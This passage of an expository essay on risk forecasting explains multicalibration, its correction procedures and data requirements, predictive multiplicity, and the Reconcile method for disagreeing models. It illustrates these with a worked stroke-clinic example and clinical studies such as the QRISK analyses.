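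Another philosopher, Benjamin Eva, would first decide which groups are socially significant and accept errors that cancel out within them. Hu finds this unattractive too. If a tool treats an older driver with good credit worse than a comparable younger driver, it doesn't help the older driver that older drivers with bad credit are treated better than their younger counterparts.

Hu is right that passing the check in a few groups does not settle what one person's score means, but failing it is more informative. If an 8 goes with a rate of 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women, anyone who knows those rates and a defendant's sex can make a better forecast, even if sex is not the "right" reference class for that defendant. Hu's argument does not rule out this use of calibration, and she expects people who treat calibration as a diagnostic to keep supporting it.

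### Whether only a perfect forecaster can pass in every group

Hu also claims that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group. To prove this, she puts all the people that any given imperfect forecaster got wrong into one group, where the forecasts will be miscalibrated. In the clinic, the 37 or 38 smokers under 60 who have strokes form a group in which the two-factor forecaster predicts a 15% stroke rate and the actual rate is 100%.

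The proof works if an evaluator may choose groups by looking at the outcomes. Even a 50% forecast for a fair coin then fails, because the evaluator can choose the group of tosses that landed heads, where the rate of heads is 100%. Dawid's strictest test, described earlier, allows only subsets that someone could pick out in advance using the forecaster's information. Age and smoking divide the clinic's patients into four groups, which can be combined in 15 ways, including each group alone and all four together. The two-factor forecaster's average forecast equals the observed rate in all 15, although its forecasts of 5% to 35% are far from perfect predictions.

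If the information includes patients' names, any list of patients written in advance could define a group, and one possible list contains exactly the people who will have strokes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only groups that make up at least a fixed share of the population and that a simple rule picks out, such as a combination of four facts or a small decision tree. A random list does not qualify, because describing it takes about one bit of information per person. Multicalibration requires calibration in every group that qualifies.

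Hu thinks multicalibration makes progress only insofar as it approaches a solution to the reference class problem. This is fair if the aim is to find Emily's one true probability. A tool calibrated for every combination of race, age and sex would put Emily's risk at 70%, and another fact about her could still change the number. But "70%, given her race, age and sex" can be correct, and an evaluator can check it, even if no one can predict perfectly.

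### How the correction works

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed how to turn any set of forecasts into a multicalibrated one. A simplified version, which checks only each group's average forecast, has four steps.

1. List the groups and choose a tolerance, such as one percentage point.
2. Find a group in which the average forecast and the observed rate differ by more than the tolerance.
3. Shift the forecast of everyone in that group by the difference.
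4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every group is within the tolerance.

Suppose the clinic applies this to the age forecaster, who gives 10% to patients under 60 and 30% to the others, and lists four groups: smokers, non-smokers, under 60 and over 60. The forecasts are calibrated in both age groups. Among smokers, the average forecast is 20% but the rate is 25%, so the forecasts are 5 points too low. Among non-smokers, they are 5 points too high. After the clinic raises every smoker's forecast by 5 points and lowers every non-smoker's by the same amount, the four kinds of patient have forecasts of 5%, 15%, 25% and 35%. These match the two-factor forecaster's numbers, although the clinic never listed a group that combined age and smoking.

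One pass is usually not enough. As Okoroafor (2026) points out in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, recalibrating each group separately fails when groups overlap, because correcting one group can disturb another's calibration. Suppose a second clinic has the same stroke rate as the first for each kind of patient, but has 400 smokers and 100 non-smokers under 60, and 100 smokers and 400 non-smokers over 60. Its smokers have fewer strokes than its non-smokers (19% against 21%), only because so many of them are young. At this clinic, the age forecaster gives 13% to everyone under 60 and 27% to everyone else.

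| | Smokers under 60 | Non-smokers under 60 | Smokers over 60 | Non-smokers over 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age forecaster | 13.0% | 13.0% | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| After correcting by smoking | 16.2% | 9.8% | 30.2% | 23.8% |
| After correcting by age | 14.3% | 7.9% | 32.1% | 25.7% |
| After correcting by smoking again | 15.4% | 6.7% | 33.3% | 24.6% |
| Observed rate | 15% | 5% | 35% | 25% |

At the start, the forecasts for smokers are 3.2 points too low. Correcting this makes the forecasts for patients under 60 too high by 1.9 points, and correcting that makes the forecasts for smokers too low again, by 1.2 points. The errors shrink each time, and after the third correction all four listed groups are within one point, so the process stops. The two small groups that the clinic did not list, non-smokers under 60 and smokers over 60, are still 1.7 points off.

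The process must end because every shift lowers the Brier score. Suppose the forecasts in a group are too low by *g* on average. Adding *g* to each one lowers the group's average squared error by 2*g*² − *g*² = *g*². If the group is a share *s* of all patients, the Brier score falls by *s* × *g*². In the first clinic, correcting the smokers lowers the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.00125, and correcting the non-smokers lowers it by the same amount. The two reductions add up to 0.0025, which is the whole difference between the age forecaster's 0.1500 and the two-factor forecaster's 0.1475.

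The Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the number of shifts is limited. If the clinic starts by giving every patient a 50% probability, the score is 0.25. With a tolerance of 5 points and no group smaller than 10% of patients, each shift lowers the score by at least 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.00025, so there can be at most 1,000 shifts.

Full multicalibration also requires the forecasts to be right at each forecast value within each group, because the average can be correct despite large errors, as with mean calibration. The full procedure splits each group by forecast and checks slices such as "smokers with a forecast near 10%". The slices are smaller than the groups, so the procedure can take many more shifts, but it ends for the same reason.

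Each shift lowers the Brier score, so a forecaster does not have to choose between group calibration and accuracy, as it sometimes must between equal error rates and accuracy. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the correction can start from any forecaster but makes the model more complicated. The guarantee depends on the clinic knowing each group's true rate, but in practice the clinic has only a sample.

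### How much data it takes

If a group's rate is near 20% and its forecasts are off by 5 percentage points, the gap reaches two standard errors when the group has 256 members. To have that many members in the group, the clinic needs 25,600 patients if the group is 1% of its patients, and 256,000 if it is 0.1%.

Checking more groups also takes more data, but the amount grows much more slowly than it does for rarer groups. Among 1,000 groups with correct forecasts, about 50 will show a gap of two standard errors by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, the evaluator must require a gap of about four standard errors, which takes 1,050 members in each group. With a million groups, the evaluator needs a gap of about 5.5 standard errors and 1,900 members in each. A thousandfold increase in the number of groups therefore less than doubles the data needed, while checking a group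 that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many patients.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved bounds of the same form. In the simplified version, halving the share of the smallest group doubles the data needed, and halving the tolerance quadruples it. In the full version, halving the smallest share multiplies the data needed by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. The full version needs more data because its slices depend on the current forecasts, which depend on earlier answers from the same patients. A clinic that keeps reusing one sample this way may adjust its forecasts to chance patterns in that sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limited this risk with a method from privacy research for answering questions about data while revealing very little about any one patient.

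Later work reduced the amount of data needed for a tight tolerance. Okoroafor reports that for a finite list of groups, the data needed grows as the inverse cube of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes eight times as much data, and no method can do better. But the error in this result is totaled over the whole population. If the forecasts for a group containing 1% of patients are all 20 points too low, and everyone else's are right, the error is only 0.2 points. An evaluator who cares about that group has to set a much tighter tolerance, so rare groups still require more data.

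Okoroafor also proves, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve, that checking a model can be harder than building one. For some collections of groups too large to check one by one, a computer can efficiently learn a multicalibrated model but cannot efficiently estimate the multicalibration error of a model someone else supplies. This matters to a regulator who wants a guarantee over every group that a small decision tree could define, but a regulator with a list of a few thousand groups can check them all.

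### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

In 2021, Dwork and colleagues introduced another way to describe what a multicalibrated forecaster achieves, called *outcome indistinguishability*, which Gopalan and Lunjia Hu explain in their survey. Suppose the clinic makes two files that list the same patients with the same facts and forecasts. One file records who really had a stroke. In the other, a computer decides each patient's outcome at random, using the forecast as the probability of a stroke. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable, for a given set of tests, if none of those tests can distinguish the real outcomes from the simulated ones.

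For the age forecaster, the simulated file has about 100 strokes among smokers and 100 among non-smokers, while the real file has 125 and 75. A tester who can see who smokes will pick out the real file, but one who can see only the forecasts and outcomes will not, because the age forecaster is calibrated overall. Gopalan and Hu show that passing this second, weaker test is equivalent to ordinary calibration. If the tester can also see who belongs to each listed group, passing is equivalent to multicalibration.

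This definition does not mention a patient's true risk, so an evaluator can use it without deciding whether such a thing exists. It also helps with a limit of the Brier score. Gopalan and Hu split this score, a forecaster's average squared error, into the distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities, and the randomness that would remain even if every forecast were right. Nobody can observe the two parts separately, so a poor score might mean that strokes are very unpredictable or that the forecaster has missed a pattern. If the files are indistinguishable, none of the listed tests reveals a missed pattern, though an untried test still might.

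### MCGrad and the value of a separate correction

The largest known use of multicalibration is at Meta, where engineers had trouble with the first step, listing the groups. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only a list of facts, such as age and country, and finds the groups itself. It uses gradient boosting, which builds a forecast from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. A tree sorts people by yes-or-no questions, and the people at the end of each branch form a group. In MCGrad, the questions can also be about the model's current forecast, so the trees can find groups such as "under 30 with a forecast above 60%". Correcting these groups changes the forecasts and may create new errors, so MCGrad repeats the process. It stops when forecasts for people held out of training no longer improve, and if the first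 round doesn't help, it leaves the original model unchanged.

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, each covering 11,000 to 3.2 million people, with outcomes such as defaulting on a debt or getting a mortgage. The starting model was a logistic regression, a simple standard method. They measured multicalibration error, defined as the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group, over two sets of groups. The first had fewer than 15 groups per dataset, specified in advance. The second was a very large set formed by combining the recorded facts.

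| Method | Average fall in error, large set of groups | Average fall in error, groups specified in advance |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| A 2025 method that also uses trees | 11.9% | 51% |
| The original 2017 procedure | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |

Isotonic regression adjusts everyone's forecasts with a single curve and ignores groups. The 2025 method and the original procedure both used the list of specified groups, and they greatly reduced the error in those groups but did little for the others. MCGrad did not have the list, but on average it matched or beat both methods even on the listed groups.

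Meta then compared MCGrad with *Platt scaling*, another single-curve adjustment, on 27 models in live use, and MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them. On another of the company's platforms, adding MCGrad improved the logarithmic score for 88.7% of 120 models and reduced overall calibration error for 86%. In a later round with 65 models, the logarithmic score improved for 80.3%. The median improvement in the logarithmic score was small, about 1.4% in the first round and 0.9% in the second. For the worst-affected tenth of models, overall calibration error rose by at least 8% in the first round and 26% in the second. The researchers examined a sample of the failures and traced most of them to mistakes in setting up the data, such as training a model on one population and testing it on another.

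The live results are evidence that MCGrad makes good models slightly better overall, but they don't directly show better calibration within groups, because the measures Meta reported from live use covered everyone together. The evidence about groups comes from the public datasets, where a logistic regression probably left more errors for MCGrad to correct than a stronger model would have.

According to Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Hansen and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary isotonic regression gave better multicalibration on some benchmark tasks than setting data aside for a multicalibration step. The clinic can't train the original model on patients it sets aside for this step, so the step has to help more than the smaller training set hurts. Tax and colleagues dispute the finding because isotonic regression did much worse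 than MCGrad in their tests.

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) supports part of each view. It tested six kinds of model on four datasets covering income, credit, mortgages and medical care. Models trained in the usual way, on correct outcome labels, often had only small errors within groups, so there was little to correct. Models trained on weak labels, which give only indirect or incomplete information about the outcome, had larger errors and improved more when corrected.

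There is also a theoretical reason why ordinary training may be enough. Training usually minimises a score such as average squared error, and correcting a large calibration error in any group would lower that score. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* proves a result of this kind for large networks. As Globus-Harris and Livni Navon explain, a network trained to the lowest possible error must be multicalibrated for all groups that some smaller network can define, but the proof does not give the size of that smaller network. Training also rarely reaches the lowest possible error.

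They also analyse methods like MCGrad and show that the guarantee depends on what corrections the trees can make. If the trees can only shift all of a group's forecasts together, the average forecast in each group will be correct. To get full multicalibration, the trees must also be able to shift only the group's forecasts that fall in a particular range.

An evaluator should first measure the errors in groups, using people the model has not seen, and correct them only if they are larger than chance would produce. A strong model with plenty of well-labelled data may have no errors worth correcting. The same kind of correction can also help when two models disagree about many people, because an evaluator can test both models on the group they disagree about.

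### Groups that nobody lists and groups that nobody can test

Multicalibration protects only the groups it is set up to check. With MCGrad, the engineers choose facts instead of groups, but a fact missing from the records can't define a group. If the clinic doesn't record blood pressure, a forecast of 15% for all smokers under 60 passes every check the records allow, however much their risk varies with blood pressure. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the extreme case of a lender who knows only whether each person belongs to a disadvantaged group. Calibration then can't protect the members who would repay a loan, because the lender can't identify them. It also can't correct for past discrimination that lowered the group's actual repayment rate.

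Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025), in *Clustered Calibration*, try to find groups that nobody specified in advance. They cluster people by how the trained model represents them internally, then fit a separate adjustment for each cluster. Each adjustment stays close to the one for the whole population unless the data strongly support a difference. Across six tabular datasets, this method matched or improved on the Brier and logarithmic scores of strong methods that fit one curve to everyone. It does not have multicalibration's guarantee, and it can separate people only if the model already represents them differently.

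Even when the clinic has recorded all the relevant facts, some combinations are too rare to check. If it records 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are 77,520 ways to define a group by the answers to four of them. If each fact splits the patients evenly, a clinic with 1,000 patients has about 62 in each group. With so many groups to check and a base rate near 20%, only errors of about 25 percentage points or more would stand out from chance. To detect an error of 5 points, the clinic would need about 25,000 patients.

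Facts about patients rarely split them evenly. If a patient has four unrelated conditions that each affect one person in ten, only one patient in 10,000 shares all four, and the clinic would need records of about 16 million people to detect a 5-point error in that group. Without that many records, a doctor has to use the rate from a broader group and choose which of the four conditions to ignore.

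## When equally accurate models disagree about the same person

In the clinic, the age forecaster gives a smoker under 60 a 10% chance of a stroke and the smoking forecaster gives the same patient 25%, and both are calibrated. Doctors who use real risk models often face this kind of disagreement without knowing it, because they usually see only one model's output. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, measured how much a patient's estimated risk changes when researchers alter a model in ways that hardly affect its overall performance.

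### Six versions of one heart-risk model

When Pate and colleagues did their study, doctors in England used QRISK2 to estimate a person's risk of heart disease or stroke within ten years, and people became eligible for a statin at a risk of 10%. Pate and colleagues took the records of 3.86 million people aged 25 to 84, covering 1998 to 2015, and built a series of models, each using more information than the last. They then used the models to estimate the risks of 200,000 women and 200,000 men whose records they had not used to build them.

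The table covers people whose risk version A estimated at 9–10%. For each later version, it shows the range containing the middle 95% of that version's forecasts for these people.

| Version | What it adds | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The facts in QRISK2, such as age, smoking and blood pressure | 9–10% | 9–10% |
| B | The facts in its successor, QRISK3, such as migraine, steroid use and severe mental illness | 8.0–13.5% | 8.4–11.8% |
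| C | Alcohol abuse, anxiety, a thickened heart wall, and the numbers of medical records and prescriptions in the past year | 7.7–16.1% | 8.3–13.8% |
| D | The calendar year in which the patient's follow-up began | 4.9–15.0% | 5.5–13.2% |
| E | The region of England | 4.6–15.5% | 5.1–13.7% |
| F | Better estimates of missing measurements | 4.4–16.3% | 4.6–15.8% |

Version F differs from version E only in how it handles missing data. When a patient has no cholesterol reading, the calculator that doctors use fills in the average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity. Version F instead estimates the reading from the rest of the patient's record.

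A doctor who looked only at version A could not have seen this spread. Its 95% confidence interval for these women ran from about 9.1% to 9.9%, because the interval accounts for chance in the sample but takes every modelling decision as given. Harrell's C, the usual measure of discrimination for this kind of model, did not reveal the spread either. Among women it was 0.86 for version A and 0.87 for all the others, and among men it stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. In a population aged 25 to 84, age alone probably puts most pairs of people in the right order.

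Adding the calendar year changed the forecasts most. With everything else in the model equal, the rate of heart disease and stroke fell by about 4% with each later year of entry, or by half over 17 years. Version A ignores the year, so it gives the same forecast to otherwise identical people who entered the records in 1998 and 2015. Adding the year lowered the bottom of the women's range from 7.7% to 4.9%. Other additions affected fewer people. More than 50 prescriptions in the past year raised a person's rate by about half, and women in the North West had a rate about 27% higher than similar women in the South Central region.

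Pate and colleagues then applied the models to England's population in 2016. Version A put 6.65 million people at or above the 10% threshold, and version F moved 3.8 million of them below it, so more than half would have lost eligibility for statins. They checked whether statins explained the falling rate. The rate fell even faster among people already taking statins, by about 6% a year, so other causes probably contributed.

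Most of those 3.8 million cases aren't ties between equally good models, because version A was out of date. Comparing its forecasts with outcomes among recent patients alone should have shown that they were too high. Adjusting for the falling rate resolves that part of the disagreement. The differences between versions A, B and C are harder to dismiss because they come from adding ordinary medical facts, any of which a reasonable researcher might have included or left out.

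### Sampling, modelling choices and missing facts

Models can disagree because their developers used data from different patients, because they made different choices, or because one model uses information that the other doesn't. Pate and colleagues had so many patients that chance in the sample hardly mattered. Most models are developed on far smaller datasets, and *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows how this makes one person's forecast uncertain.

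One study built two models of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. The method was the same, but one model used 40,830 patients and the other used a random 500 of them, of whom 35 died. The study then used the *bootstrap*, which means drawing new samples at random from the same dataset and rebuilding the model on each one. It did this 10,000 times. The forecasts from the large dataset were stable. With the small dataset, one patient's forecast of 24% had a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%.

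Even when the interval is narrow, a decision can depend on which estimate is used. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would have a biopsy for prostate cancer if his risk were at least 5%. The fitted model put his risk at 5.1%, but the average over the bootstrap models was 4.7%. Riley and colleagues recommend that developers publish the uncertainty of their models' forecasts, though they don't think doctors should always present it to patients.

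*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) reports that when each model was retrained 100 times on data from the same heart-attack trial, neural networks' forecasts for individual patients varied much more than logistic regression's, even when every retraining used the same patients. Much of the variation was far from the treatment threshold of about 7%, so it would not have changed the treatment.

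In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of sampling and modelling choices by training 59,400 models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They combined 33 ways of building the model, six ways of defining and filling in the data, and training patients from hospitals in Leuven, Rome or Malmö. They trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples, then used every model to estimate the risk for the same 100 patients from Leuven. They repeated the exercise with larger training samples, using artificial patients generated to resemble the real ones.

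| Patients used to train each model | Average 95% range for one patient, same method and hospital | Average 95% range for one patient, all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points |

More data almost removed the differences due to sampling but did little to reduce the others. Even with 10,000 training patients, an average of 11% of the models would have led to a different decision about a patient than the majority. Average discrimination hardly changed, at 0.92 to 0.93.

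The 39-point figure overstates how far equally good models disagree, because some of the 59,400 models were poor. Even among models trained on 10,000 patients, discrimination ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some of the models were badly calibrated for the Leuven patients. An evaluator with enough outcome data from Leuven could have rejected many of these poor models. But the figure also understates disagreement in one respect, because Barreñada and colleagues gave every model the same six facts about each patient.

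Missing facts differ from the other two sources because a fact that nobody recorded cannot make two current models disagree. It can do so only once somebody measures it and builds a new model with it. Pate and colleagues, for example, could not test the effect of diet, exercise or genetic information because the records did not contain them.

### Predictive multiplicity

Machine-learning researchers use the term *predictive multiplicity* when models with nearly equal overall accuracy give the same person different forecasts. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) introduced the definition for yes-or-no predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extended it to probabilities and includes an example in which two models make the same yes-or-no prediction about everyone but give one person risks of 9.3% and 40.0%.

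How much multiplicity an evaluator finds depends on how similar in accuracy the models must be, how far apart two forecasts must be to count as conflicting, and how many models the evaluator tries. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared clinical models across subgroups of patients. A logistic regression and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) differed in 5.7% of the subgroups, while at least one pair among five models differed in 42.4%. Not all five met the study's standard for near-equal accuracy, and its ranking of the most affected subgroups in one part of the data was almost unrelated to the ranking in another. The 42.4% figure is therefore better evidence that the choice of models matters than that any particular subgroup is at risk.

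### Using the disagreement to find the error

Two models that disagree about many people cannot both be right about them, so an evaluator can check both models on that group. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein turn this idea into a procedure called Reconcile.

1. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, and find everyone whose two forecasts differ by more than that.
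2. Split these people into those for whom model 1 is higher and those for whom model 2 is higher.
3. In each region, compare both models' average forecasts with the observed rate.
4. Take the model and region with the greatest error, counting both its size and the number of people affected, and shift that model's forecasts in that region by the error.
5. Repeat until the models differ by more than the tolerance for only a small share of people.

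The correction in step 4 is the same kind of shift that produces multicalibration, but nobody has to list the groups beforehand because the disagreement between the models defines them. The groups depend only on the forecasts, so an evaluator can't choose who is in them based on outcomes.

With a tolerance of 4 points, the clinic's age and smoking forecasters disagree about every patient. The age forecaster gives 30% to everyone over 60 and 10% to everyone under 60, while the smoking forecaster gives 15% or 25% in both age bands. The age forecaster is therefore always higher in the older band and lower in the younger one, so the two regions of disagreement are the age bands. The smoking forecaster's average is 20% in each band, but 30% of patients over 60 and 10% of patients under 60 have strokes. Its average is therefore off by 10 points in both regions, while the age forecaster's matches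 the stroke rate.

The published procedure corrects one region at a time, but suppose the clinic corrects both before comparing the models again. It adds 10 points to the smoking forecaster's numbers for patients over 60 and subtracts 10 from its numbers for patients under 60.

| | Non-smokers under 60 | Smokers under 60 | Non-smokers over 60 | Smokers over 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age forecaster | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
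| Smoking forecaster | 15% | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| Smoking forecaster, corrected | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Age forecaster, corrected | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Observed rate | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% |

The corrected smoking forecaster matches all four observed rates and now disagrees with the age forecaster by 5 points everywhere. The age forecaster is higher for non-smokers and lower for smokers, so those two groups are the new regions. It predicts an average of 20% for each group, but the observed rates are 15% for non-smokers and 25% for smokers, so this time the age forecaster is wrong by 5 points in each region. After that correction, both models give the smoker under 60 a risk of 15%, although neither started with that number or used both age and smoking status.

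Most multiplicity research compares models of one fixed type, such as straight-line formulas or small decision trees, and several models of that type may be about equally accurate. Reconcile can produce models outside the type it started with. For example, the clinic's two forecasters each used one fact at the start and two by the end.

The result depends on the tolerance, because only gaps larger than the tolerance count. With a tolerance of 5 points, the initial 5-point gaps would not count, and the forecasters would disagree only about smokers under 60 and non-smokers over 60. Reconcile would correct the smoking forecaster for those two groups and then stop, because the models would be exactly 5 points apart for everybody. The models would then agree within the tolerance, but their forecasts for non-smokers under 60 would be 10% and 15%, when that group's rate is 5%.

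### Why the procedure ends, and how much data it needs

Suppose the two models' forecasts differ by more than *ε* for a share *α* of the population. Those people can be split into two groups by which model gives the higher forecast, and at least one group contains *α*/2 of the population or more. In that group, the models' average forecasts are more than *ε* apart, so the observed rate can't be within *ε*/2 of both. At least one model's average is therefore off by more than *ε*/2, and both are if the observed rate falls halfway between them.

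As with multicalibration, a shift lowers the Brier score by the group's share times the square of the error, so each correction lowers one model's score by at least

(*α*/2) × (*ε*/2)² = *αε*²/8.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein round the corrections, which helps to limit overfitting and halves the guaranteed improvement. As no Brier score can fall below zero, the number of rounds is at most

16 × (*B*₁ + *B*₂) / (*αε*²),

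where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the models' starting scores. If both scores are 0.1, and the aim is agreement within 5 points for 95% of people, the limit is 25,600 rounds. Constants account for much of that figure. Without them, and counting one model's score, it is 0.1/0.05³, or 800 rounds.

The same simplification gives a rough idea of the data required. If the evaluator uses one number, *ε*, for both the tolerance and the share, reuses the same records in every round with suitable precautions, and wants 95% confidence, the requirement grows in proportion to

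√*B* × ln(20) / *ε*^3.5,

which is about 34,000 records for a starting score of 0.1 and an *ε* of 5%. That again leaves out constants, so the real guarantee would need more. It is a realistic number for a national health service and an impossible one for the invented clinic, which has 1,000 patients. The records must also be new ones, which neither model's developers used.

The requirement doesn't depend on how many facts the models use or how complicated the models are. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein point out that it would be the same even if a patient's record listed the position of every molecule in the body. Adding facts shrinks the reference class for any one patient but not the region of disagreement, and the evaluator only has to count within that region.

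This is why the reference class problem shrinks when a model scores many people. In the gatecrasher case, Alfred was the only Canadian former scout at the rodeo, so there was nobody else to count. When two models disagree about thousands of patients, those patients form a large group with known outcomes. If the models differ widely for a large part of the population, those outcomes can be used to improve at least one of them, so the two can't stay equally well supported, even if doubt remains about each patient. A hospital that has two such models and uses one anyway is choosing not to use that evidence.

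### Reconcile on real data

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the first empirical test of Reconcile in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*. They used five public datasets, including COMPAS, with outcomes such as a high income or another arrest. For each dataset, they trained pairs of models whose Brier scores differed by at most 0.05 but which disagreed by more than 20 percentage points about at least 5% of people. They ran Reconcile 4,517 times, and it always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits were between 344 and 5,256 rounds. Both models' scores tended to improve, and the number of people in dispute nearly always fell to zero.

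Zero here means that no two forecasts for the same person were more than 20 points apart. At that tolerance, the clinic's age and smoking forecasters would not disagree about anybody. The tests show that Reconcile quickly removes gaps this large, but they do not show how it performs at the 5-point tolerance of the example above.

When more than two models are reconciled one after another, the result depends on the order. On a dataset about incomes, Behzad and colleagues got a final error of 0.155 in one order and 0.146 in another, so the final model is still partly arbitrary. But the method handled bad models better than a majority vote did. When they replaced some of the models with random guessers, two or three were enough to make a majority vote inaccurate, while the reconciled model stayed accurate as long as one good model remained.

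In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) used a stricter tolerance and more models. A *Rashomon set* is a collection of models that perform about equally well. They kept the best 25 models for each of four datasets and repeatedly corrected the pairs that disagreed most, moving the worse model partly towards the observed outcomes and partly towards the average of all 25. The share of comparisons in which two models' predictions for the same person differed by more than 5 points fell by 91% to 99.8%. Accuracy fell by 0.7% on one dataset and rose by up to 2.6% on the others.

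### The people who still get two numbers

Reconcile can leave models disagreeing about a small share of people. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein discuss a man called Kasey, who is one of the 1% for whom two reconciled models still give different forecasts. The models' agreement about the other 99% does not help him. They answer that such people are few enough to deserve special treatment. An institution could send their cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever forecast is better for the person.

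This policy is sensible if the leftover cases are scattered, but they may be concentrated in one small group. For any group, the two models' average forecasts can differ by up to *α* divided by the group's share of the population, plus *ε*. With both set at 5%, the averages can differ by 15 points in a group that makes up half the population and by 55 points in one that makes up a tenth. For a group that makes up a twentieth, the limit exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

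Behzad and colleagues prove a result meant to protect minorities. If one model is accurate for a group, the other will be nearly as accurate for it after reconciliation. But the proof requires the group to make up at least √(4*ε* + 3*α*) of the population. That is 97% with the settings in their experiments, 59% with *ε* and *α* both at 5%, and 26% with both at 1%. Real results may well be better than this worst case, but the theorem covers hardly any group that people would call a minority.

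A new variable can also reopen a question that Reconcile had settled. Suppose both of the clinic's models now give every smoker under 60 a risk of 15%. A fifth forecaster, who has blood pressure readings, then gives half of them 5% and the other half 25%. The forecasts again differ by 10 points for 250 people. If the fifth forecaster is right, the outcomes will refute the agreed 15% in both halves. The clinic can run Reconcile again, and the patient's estimated risk will change a second time.

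Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein see this openness as a strength. They propose publishing a model with a set of records that anyone can use to contest it. A challenger names a group, and if the group is large enough and the model's average forecast for it is clearly wrong, the model's owner must correct the model. With precautions against overfitting, the same records can test a very large number of challenges. A patient could use such a system to show that a model is wrong about people who share some feature, but not that it is wrong about the patient alone.

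### Whether agreement is evidence about one person

If two models both give the smoker under 60 a risk of 15%, how much the second confirms the first depends on why they agree. Two clinics that gave every patient the overall stroke rate of 20% would agree perfectly, and both would be 5 points too high for this patient's group.

Some training methods produce agreement by themselves. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) proves that two models trained on separate samples from the same population will give nearly the same forecasts, without any coordination between their developers, if both developers use certain common methods at a large enough scale. One such method is gradient boosting with many rounds. This kind of agreement is good evidence that a forecast is not an accident of sampling, but it is no evidence about facts missing from both datasets.

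Agreement after Reconcile is weaker evidence still, because the procedure made the models agree. The evidence in favour of the reconciled forecasts is that their Brier scores improved on new records. Haghighat and colleagues note that reconciliation does not directly correct an error that all the models share, because no pair disagrees about it. In their tests, it removed nearly all the disagreement between models but reduced the gap between each person's forecast and the outcomes of similar people by only 1% to 5%. Their measure of that gap averages unsquared differences, so it is not a proper score, but the point about shared errors does not depend on it. For example, the clinic's non-smokers under 60 had forecasts of 10% and 15% and a rate of 5%, so both forecasts were too high.

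Any number of models can also agree and still be wrong about every individual. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein imagine that God chose half of all days at random before time began, and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Forecasters who had only the dates could all agree on a 50% chance of rain and be wrong about every day, because the true chance was always 0% or 100%.

Agreement between models can still help a doctor. In the study by Barreñada and colleagues, the range of forecasts for a single patient varied from 6 to 98 percentage points between patients, even with 10,000 training patients. When models built from different samples, by different methods, all put a patient well below the treatment threshold, the decision does not depend on which of them the hospital uses. When their forecasts fall on both sides of the threshold, as the clinic's 10% and 25% do with a threshold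 of 20%, the doctor has a reason to measure the patient's blood pressure before deciding.

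## Using a clinical model in a new hospital, region or decade

A hospital that has chosen a model still has to check whether the model's forecasts are accurate for its own patients, who may be older, sicker or better treated than the people whose records were used to build it. Medical statisticians compare the forecasts with outcomes in the intended-use population, the people on whom doctors will use the model.

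The hospital first writes down the population, the outcome and the time horizon. It then tests the model on a sample of that population, adjusts the forecasts if they are wrong, and keeps checking them. A mistake in the first step makes the later steps unreliable. If the yearly risk is constant, a ten-year risk of 15% is about 8% over five years, so a hospital that checked accurate ten-year forecasts against five years of records would think they were nearly twice as high as they should be.

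### What the two main standards require

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a medical prediction model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for judging studies that develop or test these models.

| Step | What researchers report under TRIPOD+AI | What an assessor asks under PROBAST+AI |
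|---|---|---|
| Population | Target population, purpose, intended users, setting and eligibility rules | Is the dataset representative? Do its participants match the assessor's intended use? |
| Outcome and time horizon | Definition, horizon, and how and when researchers assessed the outcome | Is the definition the same for everyone, and the interval between forecast and outcome appropriate? |
| Treatment | Treatments received and how the analysis handled them | No separate question |
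| Test | Performance measures with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and differences from the development data | Is the sample large enough? Did the researchers assess calibration, discrimination and usefulness appropriately? |
| Adjustment | Any recalibration, the updated model and its performance | Adding predictors counts as developing a model, so the development questions apply |
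| Monitoring | No item | No question |

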